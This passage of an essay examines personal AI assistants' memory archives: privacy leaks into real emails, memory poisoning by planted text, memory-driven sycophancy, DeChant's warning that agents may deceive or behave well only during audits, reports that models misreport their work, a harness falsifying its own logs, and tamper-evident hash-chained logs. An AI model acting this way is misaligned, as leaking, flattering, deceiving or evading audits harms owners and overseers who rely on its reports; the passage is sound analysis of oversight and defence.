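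Goel and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning, which probably made its judgement worse, and they did not check the automated judges against human judges. Their rates are per message and those in *CIMemories* are per detail, so comparing them does not show whether models have improved. In *PiSAs* (2026), a test of assistants that serve several people at once, leakage still depended heavily on the model, with Kimi models leaking the most and OpenAI's the least.

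An assistant can also apply a stored preference in the wrong setting. An owner who likes jokes in the assistant's replies does not want them in a letter to a court. *BenchPreS* found that leading models struggle with this distinction, and that models that follow stored preferences more closely are also more likely to apply them where they do not belong.

### Gemini's emails

The messages that models wrote in these tests were never sent. In their audit of commercial assistants, Jarin and colleagues also had Gemini send real emails from accounts where it had stored an invented person's details from pasted text. They left out the other assistants, which did not send email on their own. They counted a detail as leaked if it reached the recipient without having been mentioned in that conversation.

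Gemini disclosed the tested detail 31.9% of the time and disclosed 59 of the 83 details at least once. These included a home address, an estrangement from family after coming out, emergency treatment after a miscarriage, and drinking to the point of blackouts. Gemini mostly withheld official identifiers.

The prompts targeted particular details, as an attacker's message might, or an innocent request might by chance. So the 31.9% does not measure how often Gemini would include a diagnosis in an ordinary email about a meeting. Jarin and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and it shows that a sensitive memory can get from the archive to a stranger's inbox.

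### Why a disk at home does not prevent this

If the employee kept her archive at home, the company that runs the model would see only the extracts that her software sent with each request, but her manager would still receive the email. Encryption keeps out people without the key, but it wouldn't stop the email, because her assistant has the key and sends the message in her name.

Running the model at home as well could make the leak more likely, because home computers usually run smaller models. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for memory assistants that run on personal devices, includes questions that the assistant should refuse to answer. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, leaked the protected information on 94% and 99% of these questions. The test supplied the relevant records, so the models could not keep the information private simply by failing to find it.

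An owner can choose the model but seldom trains it, and training can make it better or worse at judging what to disclose. Lan and colleagues used only 700 invented examples to train models to reason about what information is appropriate to share in a given setting. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), the models made far fewer inappropriate disclosures and performed just as well on their tasks. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model tuned to be more helpful may start disclosing memories unprompted, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

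### Notes planted by strangers

An assistant that handles its owner's email and browses the web for them reads a lot of text written by other people. The software that writes its memories searches this text for things worth keeping, and it may save a stranger's sentence as though it were a fact about the owner or an instruction from them. The sentence then stays in the archive after the conversation ends, and weeks later the assistant may retrieve it along with genuine notes and act on it. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. For example, a false note that the owner prefers a certain supplier could steer later purchases.

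To plant such a note, someone needs only a way to get the assistant to read their text, not access to the archive. The owner may have closed the original page or deleted the email long before the note has any effect, which makes the cause hard to trace.

Assistants often save pasted text by mistake, even when nobody intends harm. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in documents, Gemini reported saving 82% of the details, Copilot 76% and ChatGPT 74%. These reports were not reliable, as later questioning found only 45% of the details in Gemini's lasting memory.

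Goel and colleagues measured the effects of stored false memories by running 360 attacks of six types on MilaMem, a memory system they had built for research. They submitted the false entries to it directly, so the test did not measure how often an assistant would save them on its own. With no defence, the model's answers followed the planted memory 60% of the time.

They then added a language model to screen entries. The share of answers that followed a planted memory fell to 15% when the model checked entries before storage, 18% when it checked them at retrieval, and 11% when it did both. With both checks, the system still failed almost a third of the time against the type of attack it handled worst, which an attacker who can choose the method would presumably use.

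Screens also discard things the owner wants to keep. In a separate test, Goel and colleagues gave MilaMem rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information." A screen that enforced the rules let through at most 16% of the forbidden facts, but it also lost 16% of the permitted ones.

Storing the archive at home does little to keep out a planted note, because the owner's own software writes it, but it can help the owner remove the note. The owner of an archive like MemX, a file that ordinary database software can open, can search for the note and delete it, while someone who can only ask the assistant to forget it may well fail. Of the five memory systems Goel and colleagues tested, the best carried out 47% of spoken-style deletion requests, and none carried out more than 4% of corrections. Some of the systems had no way to act on such a request, at least as the researchers had connected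 them.

If the same planted text arrives in thousands of accounts, a provider can notice the pattern and block the text for everyone, while a person who runs the assistant at home sees it only once.

### Advice that agrees too readily

Language models tend to agree with their users, even when someone asking for advice needs to hear that they are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. A model with a record of its user's opinions, job and self-image may have more to agree with.

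In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they normally would. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The accounts came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the writer was at fault.

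Without any background, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile that software distilled from a student's conversations raised its rate by about 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, which started at 73%. The profiles did not significantly change the rates for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, but Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when it read the full conversations.

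Some of this increase may have nothing to do with the students. When the researchers supplied unrelated conversations of the same length, Gemini's rate still rose by 9 points and Llama's by 15. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information the model has about the user.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used better controls in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to get a model to agree with a particular invented person, and counted agreement only where the person's claim called for correction or doubt. Across 14 models, putting that person's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Somebody else's profile made little difference, and a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics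 lowered the rate slightly. This suggests that the profile's content matters.

All 14 models became more agreeable, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21 points (GPT-4o Mini). The researchers had tailored each message to the person in the matching profile, so the 7 points measure how sensitive the models are to a profile under test conditions, not how often an assistant misleads its owner in daily use.

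The form of the archive may also matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that read the earlier chats, and the step that extracts memories from the chats added substantially to it. A one-line note about the owner's opinions may omit the doubts and changes of mind that a transcript preserves. If this explains the difference, it is a reason to prefer something like Bush's trails, which keep the material itself, to a summary of the owner.

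A profile can also affect how a model frames a subject. Jain and colleagues had the students rate short explanations of political topics. The explanations came closer to a student's own views only if the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, and even then by no more than half a point on a four-point scale.

None of these experiments tested persuasion, in which the assistant moves its owner towards something the owner did not already favour. A stored profile could help with that too, for example by fitting a sales pitch to a known worry. Custody of the archive matters more for persuasion than for agreement. A company that sells advertising has a motive to use the profile this way, but it can't do so if the owner keeps the archive and runs the model at home. The habit of agreeing would remain, because it comes with the model. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small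 Llama model with automated graders that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when the graders rewarded the opposite qualities.

### Separate compartments

One remedy is to divide the archive so that each task opens only part of it. If the employee's assistant used only a work compartment when writing to her manager, it would have no record of the antidepressant to mention. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes applying such a boundary before a memory reaches the model, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes tying each memory to an audience for as long as the memory exists. A model cannot leak what it has not received, so this protection does not rely on the model's judgement when it writes.

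Someone still has to sort the memories, and many belong in more than one place. The employee's morning drowsiness, for example, concerns both her health and her work. Dividing an archive can also make its entries unintelligible. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* mentions a profile that names its subject at the start and afterwards calls him only "he", so a later memory about his girlfriend makes no sense by itself. Compartments also would not have stopped GPT-5 from giving the financial aid office unnecessary details about money, because a compartment for finances would hold both the necessary and the unnecessary details.

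Compartments also let software keep text from web pages and incoming mail apart from the owner's statements, so that it never treats a stranger's sentence as the owner's wish. The software can also leave out the personal profile when the owner asks for a correction or a frank opinion, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. The advice would then be less tailored to the owner, and the software would have to recognise which questions need a frank answer.

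### Permission for each use

Owners cannot approve every memory an assistant retrieves, because that could mean hundreds of decisions a day, but software can make a first check for them. Goel and colleagues argue that the model doing the task should not make this check, because it will use whatever helps it finish. They used a separate model that passed on sensitive memories only when the task clearly needed them. This reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 58% to 32%. The share of messages that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 31% to 46%, while the overall share of helpful messages fell by only about 5 points.

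Checking memories one at a time can miss what they reveal together. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, give the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a third, the user comes across a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each item is harmless alone, but together they show that the user is going to counselling at that clinic on that date.

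The researchers built 288 such cases, gave a model ordinary tasks that did not require the secret, and told it not to volunteer private facts. In 6% to 14% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used, the model stated the whole secret in at least two of three attempts. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, was small and completed few of the tasks. In a further test, removing the clues that connected the items could prevent the disclosure even though the model still saw the service, the place and the date. A filter that looks only for sensitive words would miss these connections.

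The owner's permission is most useful just before the assistant sends something out. The employee could read the email before it went to her manager and delete the mention of the antidepressant, which takes far less effort than approving each memory the assistant consulted. This restores Bush's pause for messages and purchases. It works less well when the owner has stopped reading drafts carefully, and it may not reveal a planted memory, because an order from the wrong supplier can look normal. Goel and colleagues include asking for approval among the duties of a good memory system, but their benchmark does not yet test it.

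### Showing which memories shaped an answer

Jain and colleagues suggest that an assistant should display its profile of the user and indicate which details it used for each reply, but they did not test the idea. It would help most against planted notes, because a user who sees that a recommendation rests on an unfamiliar memory has a reason to investigate. If the assistant is emailing the user's manager, it has to show these details before the email is sent.

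A display also has to be based on a log of what the software retrieved, because a model's own description of what it retrieved may be incomplete. When Goel and colleagues asked assistants what they had stored about a subject, the answers scored between 66% and 84% for completeness, accuracy and sources.

Even a perfect list shows only what the model received. The owner may learn from it that the assistant consulted a note about their job, but not that the note made the reply more flattering. To find that out, the owner needs to compare the reply with the one the assistant would have given without the note. Jain and colleagues think that models may be able to detect their own sycophancy by comparing a reply with one written without any background, and could then offer other points of view. An owner can make a rough comparison by asking the same question again with memory switched off.

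## Whether the archive makes the assistant easier to oversee

The seventh premise is that keeping an archive makes the assistant easier to oversee. If an owner asks about a strange payment on her bank statement, an assistant without a record may make up an answer. A record may let her find out what the assistant read, what it sent, and whether she approved it.

Oversight can mean that the owner watches the assistant, that the provider or a public authority watches the assistant and what people do with it, or that anyone who gets into the archive watches the owner. The last is surveillance, and it counts against the premise. It is hard to separate from the other two because a single transcript often serves all three purposes. For example, a chat in which an owner asks for help with a letter to a divorce lawyer shows both how well the assistant wrote the letter and that the owner wants a divorce.

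### DeChant's argument

DeChant (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that episodic memory, an agent's record of the events it took part in, could make AI agents either safer or more dangerous. This record includes a log of what the assistant did. It also covers much of the owner's life, because the owner is involved in most of what a personal assistant does.

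He describes four risks, the first of which is deception. An agent can deny a single action without remembering anything, but to keep up a false account for weeks it needs to know what it has done and what it has told people. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is a very crude memory, so this is weak evidence about an archive.

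The agent may also retain things its user would rather it forgot, and a family member, a company or a government may then get hold of them. Memory may also make agents unpredictable, because nobody can know before deploying an agent what it will remember or how it will apply an old episode to a new task. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner go to the neighbour's flat to borrow sugar. Later, when asked to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's flat by itself, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. Finally, memory improves an agent's situational awareness, or its grasp of its own circumstances. An agent that remembers past safety audits might learn when they happen and what they cover, and behave well only during them.

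People cannot watch everything a capable agent does, so they will have to rely on a record to monitor it. The record could also help them control the agent. An authority could inspect it to check that the agent is doing only what its operator agreed to, and users could shape the agent's later behaviour by choosing which episodes it keeps. An accurate record of what an agent did is also the starting point for explaining why it did it.

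DeChant's last benefit is that if people store an agent's history separately, they can decide how much of it the agent can access. They could, for instance, withhold its memories of being tested. Unlike general knowledge, which is difficult to keep from an agent that can search the internet, this history is not online.

He proposes four principles for getting the benefits without the risks:

1. People can understand the memories, either directly, as with text or video, or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
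2. Users can add and delete memories.
3. Users can isolate the memories and detach them from the rest of the system.
4. The agent cannot edit its memories after creating them.

The fourth is there because an agent that reports on its own performance might find it easier to improve the memory than the performance.

### The principles and today's assistants

Today's assistants come closest to meeting the third principle. They store saved memories and past chats outside the model, which still works when the user turns memory off. But if a provider has used a conversation for training, nobody can cleanly remove it from the model afterwards.

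Current assistants only partly let users inspect and change what is stored about them. Several show users only some of their stored memories. DeChant thinks a user should be able to do more than read a list, and should be able to ask whether an agent has ever done a certain thing, or what was different this time. Users can already ask an assistant such questions, but its answers may be incomplete. They can easily add a memory by telling the assistant to remember something, but deleting one is less reliable.

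Almost no assistants follow the fourth principle, because they write most of their memories themselves and several later revise them. There is a reasonable case for the revisions. When ChatGPT's background process changes a planned trip to Singapore into a past one, the memory becomes more accurate, and accuracy is what DeChant wanted to protect. Software could keep memories accurate and preserve the original record by adding the correction as a new entry and leaving the old one in place.

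Instructing the model never to alter old entries would not be enough. Feng and colleagues studied open-source assistants and companions and found that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or a prompt enforces it, and that users cannot tell which from the conversation.

The second and fourth principles are also in tension, as DeChant acknowledges. The owner is allowed to delete a memory and the assistant is not, but owners often ask the assistant to delete memories for them, and an assistant that can operate its owner's computer can also press the delete button. To distinguish the owner's deletions from the assistant's, the software has to require something from the owner that the assistant cannot supply, such as a fingerprint.

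### The risks since 2025

DeChant conceded that many of the risks he described had not yet appeared in deployed models. Jarin and colleagues have since documented two of them, unwanted retention when ChatGPT kept a deleted diagnosis and unpredictable use when Gemini put stored secrets into real emails. Planted memories, which DeChant mentioned only briefly, also make an assistant less predictable because a stranger can choose the episode it later relies on.

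The evidence on deception and situational awareness has also grown, but it bears less directly on archives. In staged scenarios, testers have repeatedly caught leading models concealing actions or misreporting their work, and have found that models often recognise when they are being tested. Most of these experiments took place within a single session, so the models did these things without any lasting memory. The results make a record that the model cannot alter more important, but they do not show that remembering its owner's life makes an assistant more deceptive.

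A personal archive could still give an assistant information that the archive's owner would be wise to withhold. If she mentions in a chat that she reviews the assistant's payments every Sunday, the remark may be saved as a memory. The software can then retrieve for the assistant the information that DeChant thought easiest to keep from an agent.

### What providers catch

A provider that can read its users' conversations can look for people who misuse the assistant. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how it does this for violence. Software scans what users write and do, using classifiers, reasoning models and lists of blocked material. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context, including any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user, or refer the case for further investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when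 conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It points out that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations. This gives a provider a reason to keep a long record that it can read.

A case in Florida shows how stored chats can help police. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*, a 25-year-old man began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about a recent breakup. His messages turned into threats to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his chats. Police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

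An officer who read the file noted that it contained only the man's messages and none of ChatGPT's replies. The police could therefore use it to judge what he had intended, but not whether ChatGPT had calmed him down or encouraged him.

Monitoring also picks up organised campaigns. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help with a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused, but the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations, and these revealed a much larger effort.

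OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* suggests that the company starts far more disclosures than governments request. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, and it lists fewer than 800 government requests for user data. Referrals to the police over other dangers are much rarer. OpenAI made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but the company gave no baseline. Without knowing how many cases its staff considered or how many referrals proved justified, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is too many or too few.

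### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. Automated software had detected the user's account, and staff had reviewed it to decide whether to ban her and whether to tell the police. They banned her in June 2025, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required. After the attack, once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed. It referred this account to the police. By then it had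 loosened its criteria for referrals, because a user may never mention the target, method and time of an attack in a chat. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it under the new rules.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

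The province sued in San Francisco in September. It alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this claim, and O'Leary's letter does not mention any disagreement. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

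The monitoring software worked the first time, and the failure, if there was one, was in what people did with the result. The same thing may have happened elsewhere. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that OpenAI suspended users who had asked about biological weapons and poisons but did not notify the authorities. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

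This work is hard even for a large team when the crime is rare. Suppose an assistant has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning a serious attack. Software that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 450 planners and about 500,000 other people. Fewer than one in a thousand of those flagged would be planning an attack. These figures are invented, but with any realistic ones the company must either have staff read the private conversations of many innocent people or set a higher threshold and miss more attackers.

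The dispute also concerns oversight of the assistant. British Columbia asked OpenAI for the attacker's conversations, including ChatGPT's side of them, and Weichel reports that the company refused. By September 26 an American journalist had revealed some of them. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that they showed ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. OpenAI had a reason to protect a user's privacy, but its own product was in question and it controlled the best evidence. A provider that holds the record can use it to oversee the assistant, but a government or a victim's family may have to go to court to get it.

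### An archive that the provider cannot read

If owners hold the only keys to their archives, much of this monitoring becomes impossible, though how much depends on where the model runs. A company that runs the model can still scan each request and the accompanying archive extracts when they arrive. If it deletes them right after scanning, it can't see the patterns across conversations that OpenAI considers important, and it will find it harder to recognise a banned user who returns.

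If a user runs a model at home, the provider sees nothing. The model can still refuse a dangerous request without anyone reading it, as ChatGPT did with the campaign against the Japanese prime minister, but people who run their own models can choose one that refuses very little. Victims and bystanders can also go to the police. The woman in Florida had kept many screenshots of her former boyfriend's messages, so OpenAI's servers didn't hold the only evidence against him. Nobody can count the attacks that would go unnoticed, but we shouldn't assume there would be none.

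But the argument for letting providers read archives applies equally to paper diaries, private letters and conversations at home, all of which have at times contained plans for murder. Most societies keep these private unless the police have grounds to suspect a particular person. Assistants might warrant a different rule because they can help carry out the plan, and the company supplies that help. Both are reasons to monitor requests for dangerous assistance, but they give much less support to searching years of stored memories for signs of a troubled mind.

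### Deleting the evidence

An owner who can delete anything can also delete evidence of what the assistant did. A man could have his assistant send hundreds of abusive messages to a colleague, then erase the conversations. An owner whose assistant made a bad investment on his instructions could delete those instructions before demanding compensation from the provider. Deletion may also hurt the owner, since a controlling partner who knows the PIN could use the assistant to empty the owner's bank account and then clear the history.

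Forbidding deletion would solve this but would remove every protection that deletion gives. It would also keep far more than anyone needs. An investigator trying to find out who ordered a payment, for example, does not need two years of chats about the owner's marriage.

It is better to keep the activity log separate from the archive of the owner's life. The owner can then erase anything from the archive, while the log keeps a short account of each outward action, such as an email, a purchase or a change to a file. Even a short log reveals something private, since a payment to a clinic is a fact about the owner's health, but it reveals much less than the conversations that led to the payment. The assistant should also be unable to alter log entries once it has written them, as DeChant's fourth principle requires.

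### Chaining the entries

Separation does not stop the owner from altering the log, or the provider if the provider keeps it. A technique called a hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a change to a single character gives a different one, and nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the text or find a second text with the same code. In a chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

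h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Anyone who changes entry 42 therefore changes h(42), and with it h(43) and every later code.

The chain alone does not stop someone who holds the whole log from changing an entry, because that person can recalculate all the codes after it. Another party, the witness, therefore has to keep a copy of the codes. This might be a time-stamping service or a consumer organisation. The owner's software keeps the entries at home and sends the witness each new h(i). The witness returns a signed receipt, so that it cannot later substitute a different code and make an honest owner look like a forger.

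The witness learns when and how often the assistant acts, but not what it does, provided that every entry includes a long random number. Without that number, someone who has both h(41) and h(42) could guess at entry 42, calculate the code for each guess, and check whether it matches. They could quickly find an entry like "Paid $60 to the clinic" this way.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) is one of several published designs that follow this pattern. It encrypts the contents of each entry and stores them separately. The software combines the codes of about 100 entries into one and posts only that code to a public blockchain, so two organisations in a dispute don't need to have agreed on a witness beforehand. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 entries. Each entry has its own key, so the operator can show an auditor three entries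 out of a thousand without exposing the others.

They also tested the parts separately. A chain alone missed changes to the final entry, since no later code depended on it. It also could not expose an operator who kept two complete but conflicting logs and showed a different one to each side. Combining the codes in batches caught changes to the final entry, but only the codes posted outside exposed the conflicting logs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that a log kept within the operator's own systems still requires people to trust the operator.

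*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes software that erases the contents of old entries but keeps the entries themselves, and records each erasure in the chain. A personal log could do much the same. If an owner erases the text of entry 42, an investigator can still check entry 43, because the check needs only h(42), which the witness has. The owner regains some privacy, and the investigator can see that something is missing.

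### A disputed payment

Suppose an assistant pays a roofing company $1,240, and its owner says that she approved a deposit of $240. Her log contains three relevant entries:

- Entry 41: the assistant read an emailed invoice for $1,240.
- Entry 42: the owner tapped "approve" on a request to pay $1,240.
- Entry 43: the assistant ordered the bank to pay $1,240.

An arbitrator takes h(40) from the witness and the three entries from the owner, then calculates h(41), h(42) and h(43). If all three match the witness's copies, nobody has altered, removed or reordered these entries since the witness received the codes on the day of the payment. A match therefore shows that the owner did not insert the invoice afterwards to blame the roofer, and that the provider did not insert the approval afterwards to protect itself. If the owner had changed $1,240 to $240 in entry 42, h(42) and h(43) would no longer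 match.

The calculation can show that the chain is intact even if entry 42 was false when the software wrote it. A fault might have put $240 on the screen and $1,240 in the log. Her son might have tapped the button on her unlocked phone. The assistant could also have accurately recorded reading a forged invoice.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this problem with a coding agent. The program that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. They had one harness chain its log entries and falsify them as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

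Logs can also be unreliable without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs had such gaps. Careful reading doesn't reliably expose false logs either. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each, one AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the genuine logs. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the genuine logs. An owner would therefore learn little by asking a second assistant to check the first one's log.

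### A second record from someone else

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that stronger cryptography cannot fill such gaps. For example, if an assistant made three payments with the owner's approval, then made a fourth without it and left that one out of the log, the log would be the same as if the fourth payment had never happened. No one can therefore establish from the log alone that the owner approved every payment.

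The remedy is a record that the assistant does not write, such as the bank's record of payments. If the bank statement shows four payments from the assistant and the assistant's log shows three, the log is missing one. The bank can also settle the argument about the $1,240 if it asks the owner, through its own app, to approve a named payee and an exact amount. Zhao distinguishes this kind of approval from a tap in the agent's own window, which shows only that the agent's software recorded a tap under someone's account. If the assistant was supposed to pay only with approval through the bank, and the bank's complete records contain none for $1,240, then the assistant broke the rule. If the bank has lost its records for that day, Zhao would call the question undecidable and name the missing record rather than presume guilt. The bank's records cannot show whether the owner understood what she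 was approving.

Dai and colleagues tested the idea by keeping a second log outside the harness, covering the harness's messages to and from the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm about fabricated entries on 84 genuine logs. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined keeps such a record.

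For a personal assistant, however, a complete second log would give someone else a record of much of the owner's life. The model's provider could supply an independent record, since it may store a copy of every request, but a privacy-minded owner would choose a provider that stores nothing. Banks, mail services and shops are better sources because each already has a record of its own dealings with the assistant and doesn't need to see the rest.

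Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. As Zhao notes, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Whether the article applies depends on what the system is for, and an assistant that books restaurants and pays household bills may well fall outside it.

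Outside records also cover only what the assistant sends out. No bank or mail service can confirm which memories the software retrieved before it advised its owner to leave her job, or whether her profile made the advice more agreeable. Her only evidence on either question is the log that the assistant's own software wrote.
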